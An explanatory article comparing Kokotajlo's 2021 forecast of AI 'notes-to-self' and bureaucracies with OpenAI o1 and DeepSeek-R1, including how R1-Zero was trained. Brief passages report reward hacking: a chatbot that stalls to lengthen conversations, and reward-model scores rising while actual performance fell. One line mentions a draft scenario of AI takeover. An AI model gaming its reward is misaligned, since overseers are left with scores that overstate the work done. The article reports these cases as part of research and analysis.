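# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI models that reason in text, compared with OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1

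## What the 2021 post said about models reasoning in text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Whether "reasoning" is the right word for what these models do is disputed, and the science is "far from settled", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

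The blog post *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described something similar to o1 three years before its release. It tells a story of AI progress year by year from 2022 to 2026, in which language models write notes for their own later use, programmers link many model calls into larger programs, and developers make models run longer before they answer. Daniel Kokotajlo published the post on the discussion site LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a longer scenario of the same kind, in 2025.

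### How Kokotajlo wrote the story

Kokotajlo wrote the post for the Vignettes Workshop, aiming to produce a "future history" as detailed and realistic as he could manage. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if all of it had happened, and so on for each later year. He contrasted this with most stories, in which the writer picks an ending and arranges events to reach it. He intended to continue past 2026, but his unfinished draft of 2027 had AI systems taking over, which he found difficult and confusing to write about, so he published the earlier years first.

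Each year in Kokotajlo's story builds on the one before, so early mistakes carry forward. He acknowledged that he found his continuation implausible at numerous points and kept it because he could think of nothing better. In *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote that he "fully expect[ed] the actual world to diverge quickly" from the story, and he invited critics to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. The post attaches no probabilities to its events, so each passage is a best guess at what comes next, which is weaker than a forecast he would have bet on.

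### Why it matters whether a model writes anything down

One of the four passages on reasoning uses the term "forward pass", which means one run of a neural network from input to output. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a transformer, a type of network that sends its input through a fixed number of layers. The network then outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A longer question gives the layers more to process, but the number of layers stays the same however long or hard the question is. A model that has to give its answer in its first token therefore has only one forward pass to work it out, however many steps the problem has.

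Writing out intermediate results loosens this limit, because every later pass receives them as input and can build on them. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern Branwen explains that models like GPT-3 have no recurrent state, so they must reuse their own output as working memory. Branwen speculates that they seldom do this unprompted because people rarely show their working in the text that such models learn to imitate.

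Fixed computation per token fairly described the models Kokotajlo had in mind in 2021, but newer designs may differ. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique for working outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models.

### The four passages

For 2022, Kokotajlo predicted, "The first prompt programming libraries start to develop, along with the first bureaucracies." A prompt is the text that a user or program gives to a model. Early users of GPT-3 spoke of "prompt programming" because, as Branwen's *GPT 3* puts it, the prompt acts as a program that sets the model to a new task. Kokotajlo's "libraries" extend the idea to ordinary code that calls a model with chosen prompts and uses the outputs. His "bureaucracies" are programs that combine many such calls into a larger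 structure.

Kokotajlo gives the example of an assistant that someone tells to buy a USB stick. A large bureaucracy receives the command and activates the "smart buyer" skill, a smaller bureaucracy within it that searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase. Another skill might build a personal website from the user's files. In his story, these programs "aren't really that useful yet" in 2022, and most of the new apps still do not work in 2023.

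In Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024, some of the apps start working, but the models underneath are still not very "agentic" (good at pursuing a goal over many steps). He compares a forward pass to a "snap judgment", which draws on a lot of experience but involves no reasoning. Some bureaucracies try to get around this limit by creating a "stream of consciousness" in text, in which each forward pass leaves "notes-to-self" for the next. Even with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the AIs get "distracted", and the text drifts off topic and ends in gibberish. Impressive demonstrations are easy to make, but for most tasks nobody can yet get acceptable results every time.

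For 2025, Kokotajlo predicts a breakthrough in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Developers make a large pre-trained model one component of a bureaucracy, then fine-tune the whole system by RL until it plays as well as human experts. Many of the bureaucracy's parts are learned neural networks, whereas earlier bureaucracies relied on prompts alone. Models already have trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and making them bigger has lost its appeal. Kokotajlo writes, "What's cool is making them run longer" before they answer, inside bureaucracies of various designs. Experts work on cleverer designs and on ways to train them so that they generalise.

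In the forecast for 2026, the same technology yields AI assistants that "finally work for various serious economic tasks". People can now do what they dreamed of doing with GPT-3 in 2021, and it "just took bigger and more advanced models".

The phrases "chain of thought" and "inner monologue" don't appear in the post, and it doesn't mention notes to self after the 2024 section. Kokotajlo never writes that the notes stopped wandering or that anyone trained a model to keep them on track. In the 2025 section, he attributes models' longer running times to the design and training of bureaucracies, though a reader may suppose that the models fill the time with text.

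### One multiplication, done three ways

Calculating 17 × 24 shows how these ideas differ. Suppose first that a model must answer at once, with no written working. If 408 is a single token, the model must do all of the arithmetic in one forward pass. It may succeed, perhaps because the product was common in its training text, but it is less likely to succeed with larger numbers.

A model that writes notes to itself can work out 17 × 24 in steps. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. One model writes one continuous text, and the model itself chooses to split 24 into 20 and 4. The weakness is that an error in one step carries into later steps. If the model writes 78 instead of 68, the sum becomes 418 unless the model corrects the error.

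Branwen offers a toy calculation of how errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability *P*, and any error spoils every step after it, then all *n* steps come out right with probability *P*ⁿ. A model that is right 90% of the time per step would solve a five-step problem about 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it would solve a five-step problem about 95% of the time, but a hundred-step problem only about 37% of the time. This is one plausible reason for the failure Kokotajlo imagined for 2024, when models would produce long streams of text but still be careless. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that a model never goes back and corrects its errors.

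A bureaucracy handles the same product through separate calls:

1. The program asks a planner call how to break up the problem, and gets back 17 × 20 and 17 × 4.
2. It sends each part to a solver call, receives 340 and 68, and adds them.
3. It sends the total to a checker call with an instruction to work out the product another way. The checker computes 24 × 10 + 24 × 7 = 240 + 168 = 408, and the totals match.

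If a solver had returned 78, the mismatch between 418 and 408 would have made the program try again. Here a programmer chose the planner, solvers and checker in advance, and ordinary code passes the text from one to the next. The model could also write notes before replying to any of these calls, so the two techniques combine easily, but each works without the other and without RL. RL changes the network itself, and developers can apply it to a single model that writes notes or, as in the story's 2025, to a whole bureaucracy.

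### Kokotajlo's own translation, five years on

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo what he had meant by "bureaucracies". Kokotajlo said that once models predict text well, the obvious next step is to train them to generate it, which gives chatbots. The step after that is to train them to produce "lots and lots of text" so that they make incremental progress towards better answers. "That's basically chain of thought", he said, adding that the post had called it "notes to self". Next come more complicated frameworks, in which one agent calls another and a further one reviews the work. He said these were the bureaucracies, which people now call agent frameworks.

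"Chain of thought" is a good translation of "notes to self", because a chain of thought is essentially text that each forward pass leaves for the next. The context differs a little, since a chain of thought normally leads up to an answer, whereas the 2021 "stream of consciousness" reads more like the running log of a system working on a task.

The bureaucracies in the story closely resemble agent frameworks in 2022, but less so in 2025. The smart buyer of 2022, which searches and compares, would look like an agent framework today. But agent frameworks are usually software wrapped around a model that someone else has already trained, while the Diplomacy system of 2025 has many learned parts that its builders train together.

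The interview differs most from the 2021 post in the order of events. In the interview, chain of thought comes first and bureaucracies build on it. In the post, bureaucracies arrive in 2022, and the stream of notes appears in some of them by 2024 but works poorly. Training on long text is also a separate step in the interview. In the post, fine-tuning doesn't fix the notes, and the training that succeeds is applied to the whole bureaucracy. Kokotajlo's translation of the individual terms is fair, but his sequence is tidier than the one in the post and closer to what later happened.

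### What people already knew in August 2021

Collier also asked whether anyone had been working on bureaucracies at the time. Kokotajlo did not remember, and said he had been "reasoning through the implications of the technology that was already available". Some of that technology was closer to what his story described than he implied.

According to Branwen, early users of GPT-3 noticed in July 2020 that it failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, but could often solve them if the user set up a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the steps. Some used OpenAI's API, and others used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose paid "Dragon" setting ran on GPT-3. Branwen calls the tricks that grew from this "inner monologue" and notes that academic groups later rediscovered it under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought".

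*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (Robertson, 2020) describes one of these experiments in detail. Robertson used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, and began by asking the model how to do it. Its first explanation made no sense, and it improved only when Robertson pointed out the flaw. Robertson then set up two instances of GPT-3, one to split the first number off the list and the other to add that number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, they correctly gave totals of 9, 12, 16 and 21. The model did badly on larger sums. In one run it gave 455 + 38 as 483, without carrying the 1.

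Robertson did this a year before the post, and it nearly meets Kokotajlo's definition of a bureaucracy. In the comments, Robertson also suggested prompting further instances to "check" output. The setup lacked the program, so Robertson moved the text between the instances by hand, and twice asked again after getting a non-answer. One commenter cautioned that such demonstrations can hide how much of the work the human is doing.

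Reynolds and McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* in February 2021, six months before Kokotajlo's post. They credited Robertson and other hobbyists and tried to remove the human from the process. They explicitly made the forward-pass argument that a question that forces the verdict into the first token confines the computation to a single pass and deprives the model of "scratch space". Their remedy was a general-purpose opening such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." To detect when the reasoning had finished, they had GPT-3 compute, after every token, how likely the words "Thus, the correct answer is" were to come next. When that likelihood peaked, they inserted the words and collected the answer.

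The paper offers little evidence about step-by-step reasoning. Its scores measure translation from French to English, and it illustrates step-by-step reasoning with worked examples. In one of them, GPT-3 is given *f*(*x*) = *x* × *x* and asked for *f*(*f*(3)). It correctly writes that *f*(3) is 9 but then concludes that the answer is 27 instead of 81. Reynolds and McDonell also warned that whenever a model contributes to its own prompt, "there is a risk of derailment from the intended task". Kokotajlo's forecast describes the same problem in the AIs of 2024, which get distracted.

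So the ideas behind the story's first three years, and their problems, were already known when he wrote it. Robertson, Reynolds and McDonell all left GPT-3's weights unchanged and worked on the prompts. Kokotajlo's larger prediction was that prompts would not be enough, and that assistants would become useful only after developers trained the whole system by RL and let it run for longer.

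## When models began to reason at length, against the years in the post

Kokotajlo tied each development to a calendar year, so anyone can now check his dates. The table pairs the four passages with the events that best match them.

| Year in the story | Kokotajlo's prediction | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The first prompt programming libraries and bureaucracies appear, but aren't very useful | LangChain appeared in October 2022 | Right |
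| 2024 | Streams of notes drift into gibberish, even with fine-tuning | Auto-GPT often went in circles in 2023; o1-preview reasoned well at length in September 2024 | Right until September 2024 |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before they answer | o1-preview came out in September 2024, OpenAI announced o3 in December, and R1 followed in January 2025 | Happened slightly early |
| 2026 | AI assistants work for serious economic tasks | Kokotajlo told Collier that 2026 is "the year of the AI assistant" | Right, by his own account |

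### From scratchpads to Auto-GPT

Language models began to benefit from writing out their reasoning sooner than they do in Kokotajlo's story. In *Show Your Work*, published in November 2021, less than four months after the post, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering, which made them much better at tasks such as adding long numbers. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They showed that large models given a few worked examples in the prompt would work through new problems in the same style, without further training. In a later version of their paper, they reported that the technique raised the score of Google's PaLM model on grade-school math word problems from 18% to 57%.

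Kokotajlo wrote that some bureaucracies would be writing notes in 2024, with poor results, but he did not say when models would start. Neither paper therefore directly contradicts the 2024 passage. Still, nothing in his story for 2022 or 2023 matches the gains that Wei and colleagues reported.

His prediction about software for 2022 fits well. In October of that year, Harrison Chase released LangChain, an open-source library for linking calls to language models with one another and with tools such as web search. This prediction was probably the easiest of the four, because hobbyists had been passing text between instances of GPT-3 by hand since 2020. In a later comment under *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be "somewhat better" than those the public could use, but that after seeing how people received ChatGPT, he thought events were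 "basically on trend".

The closest match to the failing "stream of consciousness" is Auto-GPT, a program that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. A user gives it a goal, and it calls OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly. On each call the model writes its thoughts, a plan and a criticism of the plan, and the program carries text forward into later calls. Demonstrations spread quickly online, but users then found that Auto-GPT often repeated steps, lost track of its goal or ran up costs without finishing. Kokotajlo had described almost exactly this for 2024, so his passage describes 2023 and early 2024 well.

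### How o1 bears on the predictions for 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, and that the full o1 solved 74%. The model's long streams of text now made its answers much better. This happened with more than three months of 2024 left, and for mathematics and programming it contradicted the claim that notes to self would disappoint even with fine-tuning.

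The rest of the 2024 passage was more accurate. Kokotajlo wrote that for most tasks nobody could yet get acceptable results every time, and o1-preview did little to change that. At launch it couldn't browse the web or accept uploaded files, so it was far from the assistant that buys a USB stick.

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. Judged by the first model that ran much longer before answering, Kokotajlo's prediction for 2025 came true about sixteen weeks before the year began. But he was describing what AI developers would find "cool", and by that measure his date is even closer. OpenAI was the only company selling such a model in September 2024, but Google, Anthropic and xAI had all released their own by the end of February 2025.

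The same release therefore counts against one prediction and largely in favour of the next. If OpenAI had held o1-preview back until January, both would look right. A difference of a few months is weak evidence of how well Kokotajlo understood the technology, and he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

Kokotajlo's year-by-year method may also have influenced the dates, because he had to put something new in every year. One commenter under the post wondered whether someone writing in two-year steps would tell much the same story at half the speed, but a year turned out to be about the right interval.

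### What the graders concluded

The most systematic assessment, Spicer's (2025) *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, covers only 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Spicer gave each prediction 2 if it was clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong. By this count, 7 of 9 predictions were clearly right for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The yearly rows add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, although the printed totals are 8 partly right and 6 wrong.

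Spicer reports a mean score of 1.43 out of 2. The mean of the yearly rows is slightly lower, at 1.34. The yearly means fall from 1.67 for 2022 to 1.40 for 2023 and 1.13 for 2024. Spicer expected such a decline, particularly because Kokotajlo had aimed for a broadly accurate picture of the future rather than concrete predictions to be graded later.

These are rough grades. Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. Several scores changed after Eli Lifland commented on them. Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, didn't review every prediction carefully and doesn't endorse every score.

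The grading has two larger gaps on reasoning in text. It stops at 2024, so it leaves out the prediction about running models longer. Spicer also treats the "stream of consciousness" passage as a prediction, but the write-up doesn't give its grade. The passage comes up only in a side experiment, where Spicer used OpenAI's o3-mini to pick out the predictions in the post and the model missed this one.

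In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right." He immediately listed three exceptions: the date of US chip export controls, the date at which AI mastered Diplomacy, and a predicted rise in propaganda that didn't happen. None of these exceptions concerns notes to self, and Alexander didn't discuss o1. He was introducing *AI 2027*, which he had helped Kokotajlo write and publicise, so he had a reason to be generous.

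Alexander also makes the forecast look harder than it was. He wrote that in 2021, even with great effort, a person could get an AI to add single-digit numbers correctly only slightly more than half the time. But in 2020, Robertson's two instances of GPT-3 had kept a correct running total of a short list.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, does address the notes directly. Nardo credits the post with correctly predicting that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to self, then agents and bureaucracies. The post doesn't contain that sequence, which comes from Kokotajlo's 2026 interview with Collier. Nardo also refers readers to that interview and to Spicer for the detailed review, so the three assessments overlap.

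Nardo argues more broadly that Kokotajlo did well on technology and badly on politics and culture because forecasters can extend technical trends along a graph. This explanation fits Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run. It is a weaker explanation for his forecast about notes to self, since no graph in 2021 showed models getting better at using their own text.

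### How hard the forecast was

How much credit Kokotajlo deserves depends on what well-informed people expected at the time. In 2025 a reader asked him whether someone who had followed AI closely in 2021 would have found the story a "somewhat-boring default prediction". Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it seemed about right. He had also written, in a comment under *What 2026 looks like*, that many readers who thought transformative AI was more than twenty years away found the story plausible.

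Both recollections suggest that the story was less daring than it now looks. But the two groups only had to find the story plausible, which is easier than writing it and committing to dates.

Forecasts about mathematics are firmer evidence because people wrote down numbers in advance. MATH is a set of competition problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. That August, Hendrycks spent half an hour listing possible developments, year by year from 2022, in a comment under Kokotajlo's post. He expected models to reach only about 40% on MATH, even with a search program that explores many candidate solutions.

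Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group helped to create MATH, started a forecasting contest in the same month. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%, and professional forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The actual score was 50.3%. That date was halfway through the first year on Hendrycks's list, and the score had already passed his 40%. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the score for 2026. The group gave roughly a three-in-four chance that it would still be below 50.3%.

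The result came from Minerva, a Google model that writes out its working, and Google published it on the day the forecasts fell due. One day earlier the record was still about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The comparison for that date therefore exaggerates their error, just as a few months' difference in the release of o1 would have changed the verdict on Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024. But the forecasters did misjudge the longer trend. They had expected scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast.

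A commenter on Steinhardt's post offered a plausible reason. When the forecasters made their predictions, the published results for MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and neither model had used chain of thought. Anyone who extrapolated from those scores was leaving out the improvement that chain of thought would soon bring.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the record on MATH as 69.6% by June 2023. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions, kept those that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. They meant this only to teach it a tidy format, but Steinhardt suspected that it accounted for part of the gain. The result surprised him much less this time. It was near the middle of the range in his own forecast, made in July 2022, after Minerva. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported 97.3% for R1 on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

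Kokotajlo made no prediction about MATH, so we can't conclude from these numbers that he beat the forecasters. But in 2021 people who had thought hard about machine mathematics, some of them paid to do so, didn't expect models to improve so quickly. Kokotajlo singled out the technique behind much of that improvement, which an extrapolation from test scores would have missed, though he underestimated it. In his story the notes are still disappointing in 2024, two years after Minerva had reached 50% by writing out its steps. He was probably imagining assistants on open-ended errands, where streams of text did keep going wrong, rather than competition problems, which are short and have definite answers.

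### Why a story is hard to score

Much of the disagreement about the post comes from its wording. "Some of the bureaucracies" could mean two programs or two hundred, and "not nearly as well as hoped" depends on whose hopes the grader uses. The prediction that developers would make models "run longer" fits a single model writing a long chain of thought, a program like Auto-GPT that calls a model hundreds of times, or a system that retries the same problem. If OpenAI had never built o1 and companies had spent 2025 selling better versions of Auto-GPT, the prediction would still have looked right.

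The average also depends on what the grader counts as a prediction. Spicer included "the hype is building", which is much easier to satisfy than a claim about a particular training method. In the side experiment, o3-mini proposed 29 predictions, and Spicer accepted 23, including two that were not on the original list.

This makes the hit rate hard to compare with anyone else's. In the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that grades its own forecasts, 31 of the 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions count as hits, or 53%. Spicer's figure for Kokotajlo is similar, at 19 out of 35, or 54%. But the review's predictions cover only the next twelve months and mostly concern specific, unlikely events, while Kokotajlo forecast up to three years ahead and mixed bold claims with safe ones.

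In his defence, Kokotajlo wrote a whole detailed story, which gave him many more chances to be wrong than a single prediction would have. If a story contains ten independent claims and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is only about 11%. He told Collier that this is why most forecasters prefer to give a probability for one event by one date.

Few people had written anything comparable to Kokotajlo's forecast. Hendrycks's list came close, and it included good predictions, such as that models would be accurate enough to pass the multistate bar exam in 2023, which GPT-4 did that March. But a list of separate achievements can leave out how one leads to the next. Kokotajlo tried to explain those steps, so readers can now see that he expected long reasoning to come from bureaucracies, whereas it arrived first in a single model.

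## How the reasoning is produced: linked prompts or one trained model

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo forecasts that in 2025 developers will design a bureaucracy of prompts and learned networks, then tune all of it with RL on Diplomacy. They will also build a website where the system can play large numbers of people, so that it doesn't only learn to beat other AIs. Experts will improve their designs by "grad-student-descent", a joking name for junior researchers trying variations until something works.

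Kokotajlo expected the AI assistants of 2026 to combine the general understanding of pre-trained models with the ability of 2010s game-playing systems to pursue a goal over many moves. In his forecast, developers build these assistants by training bigger models for longer on more games.

### Diplomacy came early, and games were the wrong route

Meta announced Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy at a human level, in November 2022, more than two years earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning module, which predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages to fit those moves, and filters removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

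Cicero resembles a bureaucracy in that its designers linked several learned parts, but Meta trained those parts separately. The planning module learned by RL, playing against copies of itself, while the language model learned by imitating messages from human games. Meta didn't fine-tune the whole system by RL, and the language model didn't work out its moves in text. In a later comment under his post, Kokotajlo wrote that Diplomacy "happened faster than I expected, though in a less generalizeable way". Cicero's planner searches over Diplomacy moves, so it can't help with other tasks, such as buying a USB stick.

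Kokotajlo told Collier that the idea of reaching useful agents by training language models on games was "totally wrong". Companies instead built RL environments, which are tasks with a way to score the result, from mathematics, coding and web-research problems. Games also made poor business sense because playing them requires a model to process many visual tokens, which is expensive. Kokotajlo doubted that a ChatGPT able to play Minecraft would bring OpenAI much more revenue.

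His admission concerns the choice of tasks more than the method. RL can score a won game or a correct answer without a human judge, and in both cases the training starts from a pre-trained model. Mathematics is more convenient because it needs no opponents and a program can check an answer against a key. Developers departed further from the forecast by applying RL to one model writing one long text.

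### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI said little about how it built o1, but the little it said suggests a single model. According to its September 2024 announcement, a large-scale RL algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Through this training, the model learned to recognise its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the first wasn't working. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, later described o1 as "just" a language model trained with RL.

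The announcement included two charts showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME rises with more computation, the first for computation used in RL and the second for computation the finished model uses on each problem. The second chart directly supports Kokotajlo's prediction about making models run longer. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, OpenAI placed o1 in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th.

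OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, RL algorithm, training problems or reward details, and it left the numbers off the computation axes of both charts. It also showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders could therefore only guess whether o1 relied on something more elaborate, such as a search over many lines of reasoning.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

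DeepSeek published far more. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason at length without any worked examples from people. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and repeated the following steps:

1. The model receives a question, with a short instruction to reason first and then answer.
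2. It writes 16 separate answers, each with its own chain of thought.
3. A program scores each answer. For mathematics it compares the final result with the reference answer, and for code it runs a set of tests. A second reward, with the same weight, goes to answers that put the reasoning between the required markers. Nothing scores the content of the reasoning.
4. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the others in the group.
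5. Training makes the text of the better answers more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely. GRPO limits how far one update can move the model, and it penalises drift from a recent copy of the model.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number for each answer, its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 follow the format, so that the format reward cancels out. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The same formula gives rare successes more weight than common ones:

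| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training therefore depends on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

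An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this is very hard for long reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO avoids the problem by scoring only finished answers. In a test on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was that it was simpler and needed less computation.

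R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. In Kokotajlo's story for 2023, some people believe that RL could solve self-driving if the cars could crash a hundred thousand times, which nobody can afford, whereas a wrong answer to a maths problem uses only computing time.

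### How the text stopped wandering

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised it further to 86.7%. The model's answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens during training, although the reward did not favour length.

The model also began to use more reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The count of such words, from a list chosen by three experts, rose five- to sevenfold over the training run, perhaps partly because answers got longer. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents the spike as a sign that the model developed by itself. But at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The two events are too close together to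 tell how much of the later change was spontaneous.

In the paper's best-known example, R1-Zero is working on an algebra problem when it stops to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation. The printed excerpt ends before the answer, so readers can't tell from it whether restarting helped.

R1-Zero's scores strongly suggest that it learned to recover from errors, and the reward explains how. GRPO gives one advantage to the whole text. If the model takes a wrong turn, notices it and ends with the right answer, the whole text becomes more likely, including the correction. If it never recovers, the answer is wrong and the whole text becomes less likely. This may be why fine-tuning fails to cure distraction in Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024. Fine-tuning on examples of good reasoning shows a model how to stay on track but gives it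 little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it gets in RL.

In Branwen's toy calculation, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective rate per step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing all hundred steps rises to about 90%.

Self-correction also helps to explain why one long text did better than many short ones. Majority voting, which combines many calls with one rule, is about the simplest bureaucracy possible. DeepSeek found that a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The separate answers can't build on one another, so a model that usually gets a problem wrong mostly repeats its failures. A bureaucracy with planners and checkers might have done better, but DeepSeek didn't test one. Voting also raised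 R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%, so the two approaches can work together.

Some drifting remained. When DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, and their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve. Larger models benefited, which fits Kokotajlo's view that success would take bigger models. Even R1 sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning or reasons too long about an easy question.

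R1 went through more training stages than R1-Zero, partly because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, applied RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and applied RL once more. The extra stages added only about two points on the AIME but made the model much better at following instructions. R1 was strong at solving problems, but it still couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, so it was not yet the kind of assistant Kokotajlo forecast for 2026.

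### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go. The method explores many possible continuations and uses a value network to judge which are promising. Guo and colleagues split answers into parts and searched over them in the same way, but text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game. When they limited the search, the model could settle on a mediocre line of reasoning. They also struggled to train a value network good enough to guide each step. DeepSeek therefore gave up the search and kept only RL from the game-playing tradition that Kokotajlo expected to merge with language models.

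Guo and colleagues were also unsuccessful with process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of only the result. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. Using a trained model to score the steps also encourages reward hacking, in which the model being scored finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Guo and colleagues caution that their failures don't prove that either method is unworkable.

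Kokotajlo foresaw a simple form of reward hacking. In his forecast for 2024, developers reward a chatbot for long conversations, it starts stalling, and they decide to make the reward "more nuanced". DeepSeek instead used the simplest reward it could to train reasoning. It still needed a learned reward model to train R1 to be helpful, and in one experiment the reward model's scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at Codeforces problems. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward model only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of RL.

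### Whether RL creates reasoning or draws it out

The success of R1-Zero could mean that RL taught the model to reason, or that RL made it use an ability it had already learned from its training text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained by RL solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

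A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. With 128 attempts at each problem, it has a 92% chance of solving the first and the same chance of solving the second. RL then raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but with 128 attempts at each, the trained model solves only the first problem, while the base model would probably have solved both.

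Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 grade-school problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Base models also assigned fairly high probability to text written by RL-trained models, which suggests that they could have produced it. Fine-tuning a small model on R1's answers, by contrast, extended the range of problems it could solve. But all this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers left open whether much more RL would change the result.

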